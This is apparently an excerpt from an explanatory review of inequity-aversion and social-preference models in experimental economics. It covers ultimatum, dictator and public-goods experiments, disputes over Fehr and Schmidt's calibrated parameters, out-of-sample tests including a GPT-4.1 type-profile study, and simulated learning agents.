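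Fehr and Schmidt compare this prediction with the last round of twelve experiments, in which 73 percent of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing. Self-interest predicts 100 percent and their model about 97, so the model is only slightly closer. It does worse on the contribution tables from Zurich, where *a* was 0.4. The model predicts that the 60 percent of people with β of 0.25 or less would enter zero throughout, but only 23 to 30 percent of subjects did. It also does not explain how contributions decline, because it describes only the stable outcome that players eventually reach.

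### Why punishment changes the outcome

In the punishment game, a strong dislike of being behind supports cooperation. In the earlier example, three full contributors earn 24 tokens each and a free rider earns 44. Fehr and Schmidt assume that each token spent on a fine removes about five from the free rider. A contributor who spends 5 tokens therefore reduces the free rider's earnings by 25, and both end up with 19.

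If this contributor has α = 4, the fine raises her utility from 24 − (4/3) × 20 = −2.7 to 19 − (4/3) × 10 = 5.7, even though it also puts her behind the two contributors who did not pay to punish. If she has α = 1, the fine lowers her utility from 17.3 to 15.7, so she will not punish alone. Two players with α = 1 will punish if they share the cost. A selfish player who expects to be fined will contribute from the start.

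Only players who are willing to contribute themselves can enforce contributions in this way, which again requires *a* + β to be at least 1. With *a* = 0.4, β = 0.6 just meets this condition. The ultimatum offers show only that β is above 0.5 for these people, and critics later disputed the choice of 0.6, as the next section explains. If high α always goes with high β, 61 percent of groups of four contain enough enforcers. In the last round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, about 80 percent of subjects contributed everything.

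With enough enforcers, full contribution is possible, but the game also has equilibria in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that is both equal and best for the group.

The model does not explain why players in Athens and Muscat punished high contributors. A free rider who is already ahead would pay to increase his lead only if he enjoyed being ahead, so his β would have to be negative. At the price in this example, Fehr and Schmidt calculate that it would have to be below −0.75, which they consider implausible. Their function also has no term for revenge.

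### Comparing oneself with the average

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, also assume that people care about their own money and about how they stand relative to others. In their model, each of *n* players compares her share of the total with an equal share, 1/*n*. For a given amount of money, she is happiest when the two are equal.

With two players, comparing oneself with the average is much like the Fehr–Schmidt comparison, because being behind the average means being behind the other player. With three, the models can make different predictions. Someone who earns the average while one player earns more and another earns less is content in Ockenfels and Bolton's model, but in Fehr and Schmidt's she minds both gaps.

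The difference matters for punishment. In the example above, each contributor has 24 of the group's 116 tokens, or 21 percent, while an equal share would be 25 percent. Under Ockenfels and Bolton's model, a contributor could raise her share just as well by fining another contributor as by fining the free rider. Fehr and Schmidt object that the model therefore gives her no reason to single out the free rider, although people usually do.

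Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) compares the two models more directly. Economics students in Berlin chose between three ways of dividing money among a rich person, a poor person and themselves in the middle. The choice did not affect the chooser's own payment, so self-interest played no part. Every student chose before the experimenters randomly assigned groups and roles, and only the choice of the person assigned to the middle counted. In the first two versions of the experiment, with 68 students each, the models predict opposite choices.

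| Version | Rich person, chooser, poor person (marks) | Average of the other two | Total | Which rule predicts it | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2, 5.6, 4.6 | 6.4 | 18.4 | Fehr–Schmidt; largest total; best for the poorest | 84% |
| 1 | 8.8, 5.6, 3.6 | 6.2 | 18.0 | None | 10% |
| 1 | 9.4, 5.6, 2.6 | 6.0 | 17.6 | Ockenfels–Bolton | 6% |
| 2 | 9.4, 6.4, 2.6 | 6.0 | 18.4 | Ockenfels–Bolton; largest total | 40% |
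| 2 | 8.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 5.8 | 18.0 | None | 24% |
| 2 | 7.4, 6.4, 3.8 | 5.6 | 17.6 | Fehr–Schmidt; best for the poorest | 37% |

Over both versions, 60 percent of choices fit Fehr and Schmidt's model and 23 percent fit Ockenfels and Bolton's. But students chose the Fehr–Schmidt option far more often when it also had the largest total, so many of them evidently cared about efficiency, meaning the total amount paid out. That option was also always the best one for the poorest person, which might be why students chose it.

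### Efficiency and concern for the worst off

Engelmann and Strobel separated these motives with what they called envy games. The chooser was again in the middle, but could reduce the gaps only by taking some money from the poor person and more from the rich one. Of the 30 students in the basic version, 70 percent chose the option that gave both other people the most. In two further versions, the option favored by the Fehr–Schmidt model also paid the chooser the most, so the model predicts that both selfish and inequity-averse people will choose it, but only one student in six did. In one of these versions, 77 percent gave up 22 percent of their own payment to choose the option with the largest total payment.

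Engelmann and Strobel conclude that self-interest, efficiency and concern for the worst off explain most of their data. They add that this counts against particular forms of inequity aversion. A version with squared penalties and without the restriction β ≤ α could fit some of the choices in the envy games.

Two years earlier, Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, had reached a similar conclusion from 29 small games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. For two players, they write a person's utility as a weighted average,

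*U* = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff,

where the weight *w* is ρ if the person is ahead and σ if she is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, *w* falls by an amount θ. Without θ, this includes the two-player Fehr–Schmidt function as a special case, with ρ = β and σ = −α. Inequity aversion therefore requires σ to be negative, so that a person who is behind wants the other to have less. Charness and Rabin's alternative, which they call social-welfare preferences, makes both weights positive and ρ at least as large as σ. A person with these preferences always likes others to have more, especially when they are worse off than she is.

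In some of the games, one player simply chose between two divisions. The first number in each pair is the other person's payoff and the second is the chooser's. The last column shows what the 1999 calibration implies.

| First option | Second option | Chose the second option | Implied by the calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 69% | 30% at most |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley | 0% |
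| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 33% | 0% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 73% | 70% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 22% | 40% |

The calibration does best in the last two rows, where the chooser starts out ahead and can pay to reach equality. It fails badly when the chooser is behind or would fall behind by helping. About half of the subjects gave up 25 units to raise the other person's payoff by 350, which left them far behind. The 25 units were worth only about 18 cents in Barcelona and 25 cents in Berkeley, but an inequity-averse person would not make this sacrifice however small it was. None of the 36 people who could destroy an 800 to 200 split did so, although the calibration predicts that 70 percent would, because their thresholds are above 20 percent.

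Charness and Rabin also fitted ρ and σ to all the choices by the player who decided between two divisions. The estimated weight on the other person's payoff was about 0.42 when the chooser was ahead and close to zero when she was behind. On average, people help those who have less and neither help nor harm those who have more. Because the same two weights were fitted to everyone, the estimate could hide a minority who strongly dislike being behind. A third of the subjects did choose 400 each over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person.

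In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied that Engelmann and Strobel's results partly reflect who took part. The participants were students who had chosen to study economics or business and learnt in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found a much weaker preference for efficiency among people from other fields.

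The teaching is unlikely to have had much effect, because Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of introductory courses. Students' choice of field may matter more, but Charness and Rabin's results suggest that it does not explain everything. The share of participants who paid 25 units to help someone richer was almost the same in Barcelona, where most studied economics or business, as in Berkeley, where they came from a wider range of fields.

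Social-welfare preferences alone cannot explain why people reject offers in the ultimatum game. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, and someone who gives positive weight to both payoffs never prefers that outcome. Charness and Rabin explain rejections by adding reciprocity.

### Intentions

Apart from θ, all the models described so far depend only on how much each person ends up with. They therefore predict that a responder will treat a given offer the same way wherever it came from. In a 1995 experiment, Sally Blount tested this by having a random device make the offer in one condition and the proposer in another. Fehr and Schmidt report that some responders refused unequal offers in both conditions, but that acceptance thresholds were significantly higher when the proposer had chosen the offer. Inequality alone can explain the refusals of random offers, but not the higher thresholds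 for offers the proposer chose.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher kept a human proposer and varied what else he could have offered. Responders refused the same unequal offer more often when he could have proposed an even split than when he had no fairer alternative. If α is fixed, an outcome-based model predicts the same refusal rate whatever the alternative.

Charness and Rabin found similar effects by adding an earlier move to some of their games. Nobody destroyed the 800 to 200 split when there had been no earlier move. When the other player had first passed up an even split, 9 percent destroyed it if the even split was 500 each, and 12 percent if it was 750 each. Only six people did this, so it is weak evidence about how often people retaliate.

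The results on withdrawn help are clearer. When the other player had passed up an outcome that gave each of them 550 units, the share who gave up 25 units to help him fell from 48 to 7 percent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 percent in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal. Kindness had no comparable effect. After a generous move by the other player, 38 or 39 percent made the sacrifice, fewer than when he had made no move.

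Matthew Rabin proposed a formal theory of reciprocity in 1993. In his model, people want to help those who mean well and hurt those who mean harm, and they judge the other player's intentions by how fair a payoff that player meant to give them. Utility therefore depends on both money and beliefs about what the other player was trying to do. Including these beliefs requires a more complicated kind of game theory, and the model covers only two players who choose at the same time.

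The model is inaccurate when the players move in turn. Fehr and Schmidt note that, in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it allows the second player to cooperate even after the first has defected. In experiments, second players almost never do this, though they often cooperate after the first has cooperated. Like the subjects, an inequity-averse player with *a* + β above 1 cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection.

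Falk and Fischbacher's theory, circulated in 1998 and published in 2006, combines reciprocity with a dislike of inequality. As Charness and Rabin describe the early version, a player resents someone who refuses to share equally, but is less bothered by someone who only refuses to come out behind. A proposer who keeps 80 and offers 20 is therefore easier to forgive if his only alternative was to keep 20 and offer 80 than if he could also have split the money evenly.

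Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but think their function can include them indirectly. An unequal offer from a person usually signals a bad intention, so α may measure both a dislike of inequality and a wish to punish. If so, a modeller can use the same α in every game where people choose deliberately, but needs a lower α when the offer is random. This would explain why nobody destroyed the 800 to 200 split when no one had behaved badly, but not why half of Charness and Rabin's subjects paid to fall further behind.

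The evidence on intentions is also mixed. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies by Bolton, Brandts and colleagues that found no sign of reciprocity based on intentions.

### Choosing games that separate the models

Several models can fit behavior in the same game, so choosing between them requires games in which their predictions differ. Charness and Rabin argue that the experiments behind the inequity-aversion models rarely used such games. In the ultimatum game, a responder can hurt the proposer only after receiving an offer, and rejecting an offer below half always reduces inequality. More games of this kind therefore cannot separate inequity aversion from retaliation.

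Sometimes one extra option can distinguish between the explanations. In an example from Engelmann and Strobel, three people receive 9, 8 and 4, and the one with 8 can change this to 8 each. She might do so to reduce inequality, raise the total or help the poorest. If she can also choose 11, 10 and 9, which gives everyone more than 8, only a dislike of inequality can lead her to choose 8 each.

The reverse does not hold, because a person can dislike inequality and still take the larger payments. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, the third option gives her a utility of 10 − (α + β)/2, so she prefers 8 each only if α + β is above 4. In the 1999 calibration, only the most averse tenth of people meet this condition. To detect milder aversion, an experimenter has to offer smaller gains for accepting inequality.

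Charness and Rabin's comparison has a similar weakness. People gave up money in 35 percent of the cases where only social-welfare preferences could explain doing so, and in 8 percent of the cases where only inequity aversion could. But reducing inequality cost more, on average, than helping did, so a different set of games could have produced a smaller difference.

*Direct Tests* recommends first finding a function that fits simple distribution games, in which nobody has done anything to reward or punish, and only then adding terms for intentions. An estimate of α from a game where intentions already matter, such as the ultimatum game, mixes people's concern about the distribution with their response to intentions. That estimate will be too high for an agent whose offers people attribute to chance.

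## Testing the fitted models on new choices

Fehr and Schmidt chose their 1999 values of α and β to match results from ultimatum games. To find out whether these weights describe people, and not just those results, a modeller has to use them to predict choices that were not used to set them.

### Calibration, estimation and prediction

In calibration, modellers pick plausible values by hand so that the model roughly matches known results, as Fehr and Schmidt did with their four types of people. In statistical estimation, a computer searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Estimation requires a model that allows for mistakes, because someone who follows the Fehr–Schmidt function exactly never accepts an offer of 30 percent and refuses one of 40. Without that allowance, a single such pair of choices would rule out every value of α.

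Modellers often solve this with the logit rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain. If option *k* has utility *U*ₖ, a person chooses it with probability

*P*(*k*) = exp(*U*ₖ/μ) / Σ exp(*U*ⱼ/μ),

where the sum runs over all the options and μ measures how noisy the choices are. When μ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best option. When it is very large, she chooses almost at random.

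Unlike hand-picked values, estimates come with a margin of error, but a close fit is weak support for a model in either case. Suppose ten responders each choose an acceptance threshold below one half by rolling a die. A modeller can reproduce all ten thresholds perfectly by giving each responder a separate α, but those values would reflect only the die rolls. An out-of-sample test would reveal this, because the ten values of α would not predict what the same people do next.

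The test also has to match the intended use. If a model correctly predicts how many people in a new group will refuse an offer, a designer can use it to set prices for many customers, but it may be useless for predicting what one customer will do.

### The dispute over the 1999 values

In *Experimental economics* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, two of the economists who ran the 1985 bargaining experiment, used research on inequity aversion as a case study of bad habits in their field. They concluded that experimenters could profit from "tightening up our act". Fehr and Schmidt, whose work they criticized, replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), which first appeared as a working paper.

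In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt say that Binmore and Shaked accused them of claiming that the ultimatum data identify a single distribution of α and β. They deny this, saying that they picked one of many distributions that would fit and described their comparison with other games as a crude first test. This concedes that a modeller can choose among the distributions that fit the ultimatum game with the other games in mind. Some of the later agreement with those games would then result from that choice.

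Binmore and Shaked also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. In three later papers on contracts and property rights, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors had replaced the four types with two, assuming that 60 percent of people are selfish and the other 40 percent have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they used the same two types in all three papers, and simplified only because these games are very tedious to solve with four.

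The simplification makes a large difference in the ultimatum game. With the two types, 60 percent of responders accept anything and the rest demand at least 40 percent of the sum. A selfish proposer can offer nothing and have a 60 percent chance of keeping everything, or offer 40 percent and be sure of keeping the other 60 percent. Both offers earn the same on average, so the model no longer predicts which one a selfish proposer will choose. The average offer could be anywhere from 20 to 44 percent, whereas the 1999 distribution implied 43 percent.

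Fehr and Schmidt have a stronger case with predictions that do not depend on α and β, because nobody could have adjusted the parameters to produce them. In the experiments for one of the three later papers, an employer could pay a generous wage in advance and hope for hard work, or promise a voluntary bonus afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt report that inequity aversion makes the bonus contract the better one for any mix of fair and selfish people, and 88 percent of the contracts employers offered were bonus contracts. The model did worse at predicting the size of the bonus, which does depend on the parameters. It predicted an average of 6.2, but employers paid 10.4.

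Fehr and Schmidt's defence of the punishment game is less convincing. Binmore and Shaked objected that the 1999 paper used results from permanent groups, which cooperate more than strangers do. Fehr and Schmidt respond that a group with enough enforcers can settle on any contribution from nothing to everything, so lower contributions would not contradict the model. But then the high contributions in permanent groups did not test the model either. Fehr and Schmidt make the same complaint about their critics' alternative, in which people bring various social norms into the laboratory and the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. They argue that, without a theory of which norm applies, this approach can explain any result.

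In a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked deny Fehr and Schmidt's statement that they had withdrawn earlier criticisms. They also maintain that neither published reply disputes their facts. The other reply, *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009), calls their critique "deeply flawed". Both sides agree that the parameters changed between papers and that social preferences exist. The two sides could not settle whether a person has the same α and β in different games, because the 1999 comparison used different people in each game.

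### Following the same people across games

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 non-economists at Royal Holloway, University of London, each play four games. Each subject played every game once in every role and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end, when the experimenters paid for one game drawn at random. Eleven subjects' answers did not yield a unique α and β, which left 61 subjects.

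The experimenters used two of the games to measure the weights. They calculated α from the smallest share of £20 that each person would accept in the ultimatum game. For β they used a modified dictator game, in which each person chose 21 times between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and *x* pounds for each of them, with *x* ranging from 0 to 20. A person is indifferent when 20 − 20β = *x*, so β = 1 − *x*/20. Someone who prefers £11 each to the £20, but the £20 to £10 each, is indifferent at about £10.50 and has a β of about 0.475.

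| Weight | Range | Assumed in 1999 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Below 0.4 | 30% | 31% |
| α | 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% |
| α | 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| α | 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% |
| β | Below 0.235 | 30% | 29% |
| β | 0.235 to 0.5 | 30% | 15% |
| β | 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% |

The measured values of α fit the 1999 assumptions well, while β was significantly higher than assumed. But each person's α and β were unrelated (correlation −0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had a β greater than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out. This matters for the punishment game because the calculation that 61 percent of groups contain enough enforcers depends on the assumption that people with a high α also have a high β.

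The remaining decisions served as tests. Subjects made an offer in the ultimatum game and contributed to a two-person public good with a marginal return of 0.7. They also played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each earned £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected, while a lone defector earned £17 and left the cooperator with £7. If the first player cooperates, the second player has a utility of 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10β from defecting, so she should cooperate only if β is above 0.3.

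The table shows how many people had weights that predict a choice, how many people made that choice, and whether they were the same people.

| Choice | Weights that predict it | People with these weights | People who made the choice | Share choosing it, with these weights | Share choosing it, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
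| Cooperate as first player | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

For offers, contributions and first moves, the totals did not differ significantly from the model's predictions, but a person's weights barely predicted what she did. Of the 20 people the model predicted would contribute nothing to the pool, 13 contributed something. For the second move in the prisoner's dilemma, the model overestimated how many people would cooperate, but those with a higher β were more likely to do so.

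Even the agreement in totals is weak evidence. First players cooperated 21 times where the model predicts 30, and with 61 people a gap that large can be due to chance. The prediction of 30 also assumes that first players expect 41 of the 61 to return cooperation, as the measured values of β imply, but only 23 did. The model predicts that if first players had known this, nobody with a positive α would have cooperated.

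The individual tests also have limited power. With groups of 20 to 40 people, they could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. Pairing subjects by type would give an experimenter more control over whom each person meets. In 2007, Dannenberg and colleagues measured subjects' α and β, then paired them by type for a public goods game.

Blanco and colleagues also correlated all the decisions with one another. The first row below shows correlations with the threshold used to estimate α, and the second shows correlations with β.

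| | β | Ultimatum offer | Contribution | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold (α) | −0.03 | **0.40** | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| β | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | **0.34** |
| Ultimatum offer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | **0.49** |
| Contribution | | | | 0.24 | **0.41** |
| First move | | | | | **0.43** |

The correlations in bold are significant at the 1 percent level, which shows that people did not choose at random. Whether someone returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma predicted her offers and contributions much better than β did. Random error in measuring α and β would weaken their correlations with everything else, but it probably does not fully explain the difference, since the second move in the prisoner's dilemma is a single yes-or-no choice and still correlates with four other decisions.

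Blanco and colleagues suggest that the second move involves reciprocity, which also affects offers and contributions, whereas the modified dictator game measures only a dislike of being ahead. People also tend to expect others to behave as they would. This would explain why those who returned cooperation were more likely to cooperate first, and why people with high thresholds made high offers. On this account, the Fehr–Schmidt function predicts average behavior well because it can represent different motives in different games, but it fails to predict individual behavior because a person in whom one motive is strong may have only a weak form of another.

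A single estimate for the whole group hides this. When the researchers fitted one α and one β to everybody's choices with the logit rule, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the 1999 averages of 0.85 and 0.315, but they also got a μ of 13.16, which is very large for a game over £20. If utility is in pounds, an even split is worth 10 and a refusal nothing, so the rule implies that a responder accepts an even split only 68 percent of the time. In the experiment, responders rarely, if ever, refused an even split. The estimate of μ is so high partly because the fit treats differences between people as noise in their choices.

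### What proposers expect

Offers and contributions depend on what people expect others to do, and experimenters who don't ask about these expectations have to assume them. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) ran ultimatum and dictator games over the internet with a representative sample of the Dutch population. After making their offers, the 377 proposers in the ultimatum game stated how many people out of 100 they expected to accept each possible offer. The sum was €10, and the experimenters did not allow an even split.

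The β estimated from a proposer's offer depends on what she believed responders would accept. Suppose she offers 45 percent when she could have offered 30, and responders actually accept these offers 95 and 60 percent of the time. Offering 45 percent earns her an average of 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 of the sum, and offering 30 percent earns 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the higher offer looks like self-interest. But if she believed that 90 percent of responders would accept the lower offer, she expected it to earn 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. In that case she gave up money she expected to earn by offering more, which suggests that she dislikes being ahead.

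The researchers estimated the model twice from the ultimatum data, once with the proposers' stated beliefs and once assuming that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. They used both versions to predict gifts in the dictator game, where a separate group of 260 people had made the decisions. The version with true acceptance rates predicted that 67 percent of people would give nothing and that almost nobody would give 45 percent, which was the most common gift. The version with stated beliefs predicted the distribution quite well, though it confused some gifts of 45 percent with gifts of 55 percent.

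This is an out-of-sample test, on new people and a new game. Because it tests only the distribution of gifts, it cannot show whether any individual's α and β carry over. Stated beliefs are also imperfect data. Proposers estimated lower acceptance rates when asked how many people would accept than when asked how many would refuse, and the researchers had to correct for this.

Students were unrepresentative of the population. People under 35 with a high level of education minded being ahead about as much as in the 1999 calibration, while older and less educated people minded it considerably more. Aversion to being behind hardly varied between these groups. It also grew less than proportionally with the gap, so the 1999 values were about right for small gaps but not for large ones.

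The Fehr–Schmidt function rules out refusing very high offers, but about 43 percent of the Dutch responders refused them as well as very low ones. Only slightly more than 55 percent would have accepted the entire sum. Blanco's group also saw seven people refuse high offers, but pointed out that these refusals cost almost nothing because hardly anyone makes such offers. The Dutch result therefore doesn't show designers that nearly half of all customers would refuse a very generous offer.

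Bellemare and colleagues also found that people with a high α tended to have a high β, a correlation that Blanco's group did not find. The difference may come from the method. In the Dutch data, responders' refusals of low offers are evidence about α and their refusals of high offers are evidence about β, so someone inclined to refuse offers in general appears to have a high α and a high β. A modeller who needs pairs of weights should run the model with and without the correlation and see whether the results change.

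### Bargaining with unfamiliar groups

A proposer who doesn't know what responders will accept can learn from their answers. In *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups*, Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues (2023) modeled such a proposer and derived an easily checked prediction. The modeled proposer starts with a rough estimate of how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each response. In one version of the model, the proposer's utility depends only on its own money, while in the other unequal splits also reduce that utility.

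Both versions revise their beliefs in the same way, but the inequity-averse learner rarely makes low offers. When it meets a group that would accept very little, it therefore rarely sees low offers accepted. As a result, it overestimates what the group demands and keeps offering too much.

To create groups with different standards, the researchers gave responders different amounts of money before the game. Those who started with 10 or 20 units accepted much lower offers than those who started with nothing. The 420 proposers then made repeated offers out of 20 units to members of three groups, which they could tell apart only by a symbol. In some blocks of trials, the responders were people who would receive the money. In others, they were computers programmed to accept and refuse offers in the same way.

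On average, proposers offered 0.3 units more to people than to computers, and 0.7 more on the first offer. The model with inequity aversion matched the offers in both conditions, and the selfish model did not. But only the inequity-averse model had a term that differed between people and computers, so the selfish model could not have reproduced any difference in offers. A model with simple kindness in place of inequity aversion might have matched the offers equally well.

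The test of beliefs is more informative because a separate task measured the beliefs. Afterwards, 364 of the participants estimated how likely each group was to accept each offer, and earned more for accurate answers. As the model predicts, they thought the people in the most lenient group demanded more than the identical computers, and there was no such difference for the other two groups. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, with a 2.3 percent probability of arising by chance.

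### Transfer to other games

In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt called for a way to sort people into a few types whose preferences researchers could estimate from data. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, credit Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) with showing that a small number of stable types can characterise social behaviour and predict it across games. This result is compatible with the weak individual correlations in Blanco's study. A type averages over many people, so it can predict how its members will behave as a group even if its predictions for individual members are often wrong.

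Jackson and colleagues describe types in words instead of with a utility function. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 a short profile that rated a person from 1 to 5 on up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. The model then read the instructions of a game and chose an action. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five of ten game roles, the researchers searched for the profile that brought the model's choices closest to that person's. A profile can be used in any game that a researcher can describe, whereas someone has to work out what a utility function implies for each new game.

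To test whether the profiles could predict new choices, the researchers left out one game at a time, found the profile that best fit the person's other games, and used it to predict the missing choice. They compared the errors with those of a standard machine-learning program trained on data that included other people's choices in the missing game. Averaged over the games, the profiles' errors were 1.11 times as large as the program's. Predicting with a randomly picked person's choice gave errors 1.43 times as large as the program's, and predicting with a random action gave errors 1.73 times as large.

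A random person's choice is a fairly easy benchmark to beat. If choices are spread evenly over the possible range, guessing the middle for everybody gives only three quarters as much error. That would be 1.07 times the program's error, slightly better than the profiles. The researchers also used whichever number of traits worked best in each game, which biases the result in the profiles' favor. The profiles therefore seem good at predicting what people typically do in a game for which the researcher has no data, but it is less clear that they can predict how one person's choices differ from another's.

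The choices came mostly from classrooms, where participants were often unpaid, and all ten roles belong to classic games that may have appeared in GPT-4.1's training data. For 448 of the 1,734 people, even the closest profile differed from their choices by an average of more than a tenth of the possible range.

### Choosing parameters for an agent

Average values of α and β are defensible for rough comparisons, such as whether one population minds inequality more than another, but not for choosing offers. The 1999 average is α = 0.85, and a responder with this α accepts any offer above 31.5 percent of the sum. An agent that treats everyone as average would therefore offer just over 31.5 percent and expect to keep 68 percent every time. In the 1999 distribution, only 60 percent of responders accept such an offer, so the agent would earn about 41 percent of the sum on average. If it offered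 a third, which 90 percent accept, it would earn an average of 60 percent.

The agent should therefore use a distribution of values, which the evidence supports for forecasts about groups. The distribution has to come from people like the agent's users, because values from young graduates would understate how much older people mind having more than others. The utility function is worth using only where nobody has measured acceptance rates, and the designer should check its predictions as soon as data arrive. If people in the new game act on expectations about one another, the designer also needs data on those expectations.

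No study here supports measuring one person's α and β in one game and relying on them in a different one. It is more defensible to start with the distribution and update it with the person's own choices in the same kind of decision. Suppose a customer drawn from the 1999 types refuses 30 percent. Only people with α = 1 or α = 4 do that, so the customer has α = 1 with a probability of 75 percent and α = 4 with a probability of 25 percent. Offering a third, which only the first type accepts, would earn the agent 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 of the sum on average. Offering 4/9, which both types accept, would earn 0.56, so a single refusal raises the best offer from a third to 4/9. An agent that allows for mistakes would need more than one refusal to become so sure, and would have to try a lower offer now and then to find out whether it is offering too much.

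## Putting fitted models into simulated agents

Researchers put descriptive models of fairness into simulated agents to check whether the agents play as people did in the laboratory. They also use computational models of fairness in these agents, to check whether the agents bargain or share work well.

### Whether learning alone is enough

In 1995 Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed that players in the ultimatum game repeat what has paid off before, an explanation that leaves out fairness. In *The value of values and norms in social simulation* (2019), Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker tested a version of this rule against human data.

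In their version, each player has 11 options, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of a tenth. A proposer's option is the amount to keep, and a responder's option is the most she will let the proposer keep. Each option has a weight, and the player picks it with a probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the player adds the money earned to the weight of the option just used.

Suppose the sum is 1,000 and every option starts with a weight of 50. If a proposer keeps 600 and the responder accepts, that option's weight rises to 650, and the chance of choosing it again rises from 9 to 57 percent. The starting weights determine how fast the proposer learns. If they were 5,000, the same success would raise the chance only to 10 percent.

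Responders in such a population can reject low offers even though nobody minds inequality. A responder who accepts 100 adds only 100 to the weight of the option that let her accept, so responders are slow to learn that low offers are worth taking. Proposers earn nothing from demands that responders refuse, so they come to favour those that are accepted.

Mercuur and colleagues had data on 5,950 human demands and replies from five studies. They let 32 simulated players interact for 500 rounds, to represent experience outside the laboratory, and compared the result with 310 first-round games between people. They did the same with two other kinds of agent, running each kind until its behaviour settled.

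| Players | Average offer (% of the sum) | Standard deviation of offers | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 43.8 | 12.9 | 81% |
| Agents that repeat what paid off | 44.9 | 25.9 | 60% |
| Agents that weigh wealth against fairness | 43.9 | 10.4 | 82% |
| Agents that follow norms | 50.6 | 17.8 | 50% |

The agents that repeat rewarded actions make about the right offer on average, but only because their responders refuse twice as many offers as people do. They also learn implausibly fast. The best fit required starting weights of about 1.4, so a proposer whose demand of 600 is accepted once repeats it with a probability of 98 percent. However, Mercuur and colleagues tested only equal starting weights. Roth and Erev had roughly reproduced human play in the ultimatum game with random ones, so the failure is evidence against only one form of the learning rule.

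The agents that weigh wealth against fairness fit much better. They value fairness most at an even split, and the weight they give it varies from agent to agent. The researchers chose the average and spread of these weights from about 80,000 combinations to match two numbers, the average offer and the acceptance rate. With two adjustable numbers and two targets, a close fit is unsurprising. The spread of offers was not a target, and the agents' offers vary somewhat less than people's.

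Agents with fixed values never change their behaviour, so they cannot reproduce the shifts in people's offers and replies over ten rounds. Agents that follow norms can change, because their responders accept any offer at least as good as the average they have seen, and their proposers look for the point between demands that succeeded and demands that failed. When Mercuur and colleagues started the norm followers off with human first-round behaviour, their offers stayed close to human offers, but the acceptance rate dropped to about half. It dropped because, after one round, each responder compares the next offer with the only one it has received, and about half of the next offers are worse. A mixture of about 10 norm followers and 22 agents with fixed values came closest to human play over the ten rounds, though it did not reproduce a late rise in acceptance.

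### Inequity aversion as the thing agents learn from

*Artificial adaptive agent model characterized by learning and fairness*, by Hayashida, Nishizaki and Katagiri, combines learning with the Fehr–Schmidt function. The system has 100 proposers and 100 responders, each controlled by a small neural network that takes in the results of past games and produces an offer or a reply. A genetic algorithm improves the networks over 3,000 generations by copying the more successful ones more often, mixing their parts and adding random changes. It measures success by Fehr–Schmidt utility instead of money. For example, a responder with α = 1.1 that accepts $1 out of $10 gets 1 − 1.1 × 8 = −7.8, which is worse than the zero it gets by refusing, so networks that refuse such offers spread.

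The researchers tried 2,541 combinations of weights and kept the one whose results came closest to the pooled offers and acceptance rates from Roth's four-country experiment. In the best fit, responders have α = 1.1 and proposers have α = 0.4 and β = 0. The simulated offers settled at about $3.85, and responders accepted 68 percent of them.

So the simulated proposers in the best fit do not mind being ahead at all. They offer nearly 40 percent because they have learnt what responders refuse. This agrees with the finding that, in each country Roth studied, the most common offer was the one that earned proposers the most. Yet the same simulated proposers would give nothing in a dictator game, whereas most of the paid dictators in Forsythe's experiment gave something. A simulation can therefore match people's offers in one game using motives that predict the wrong behaviour in another.

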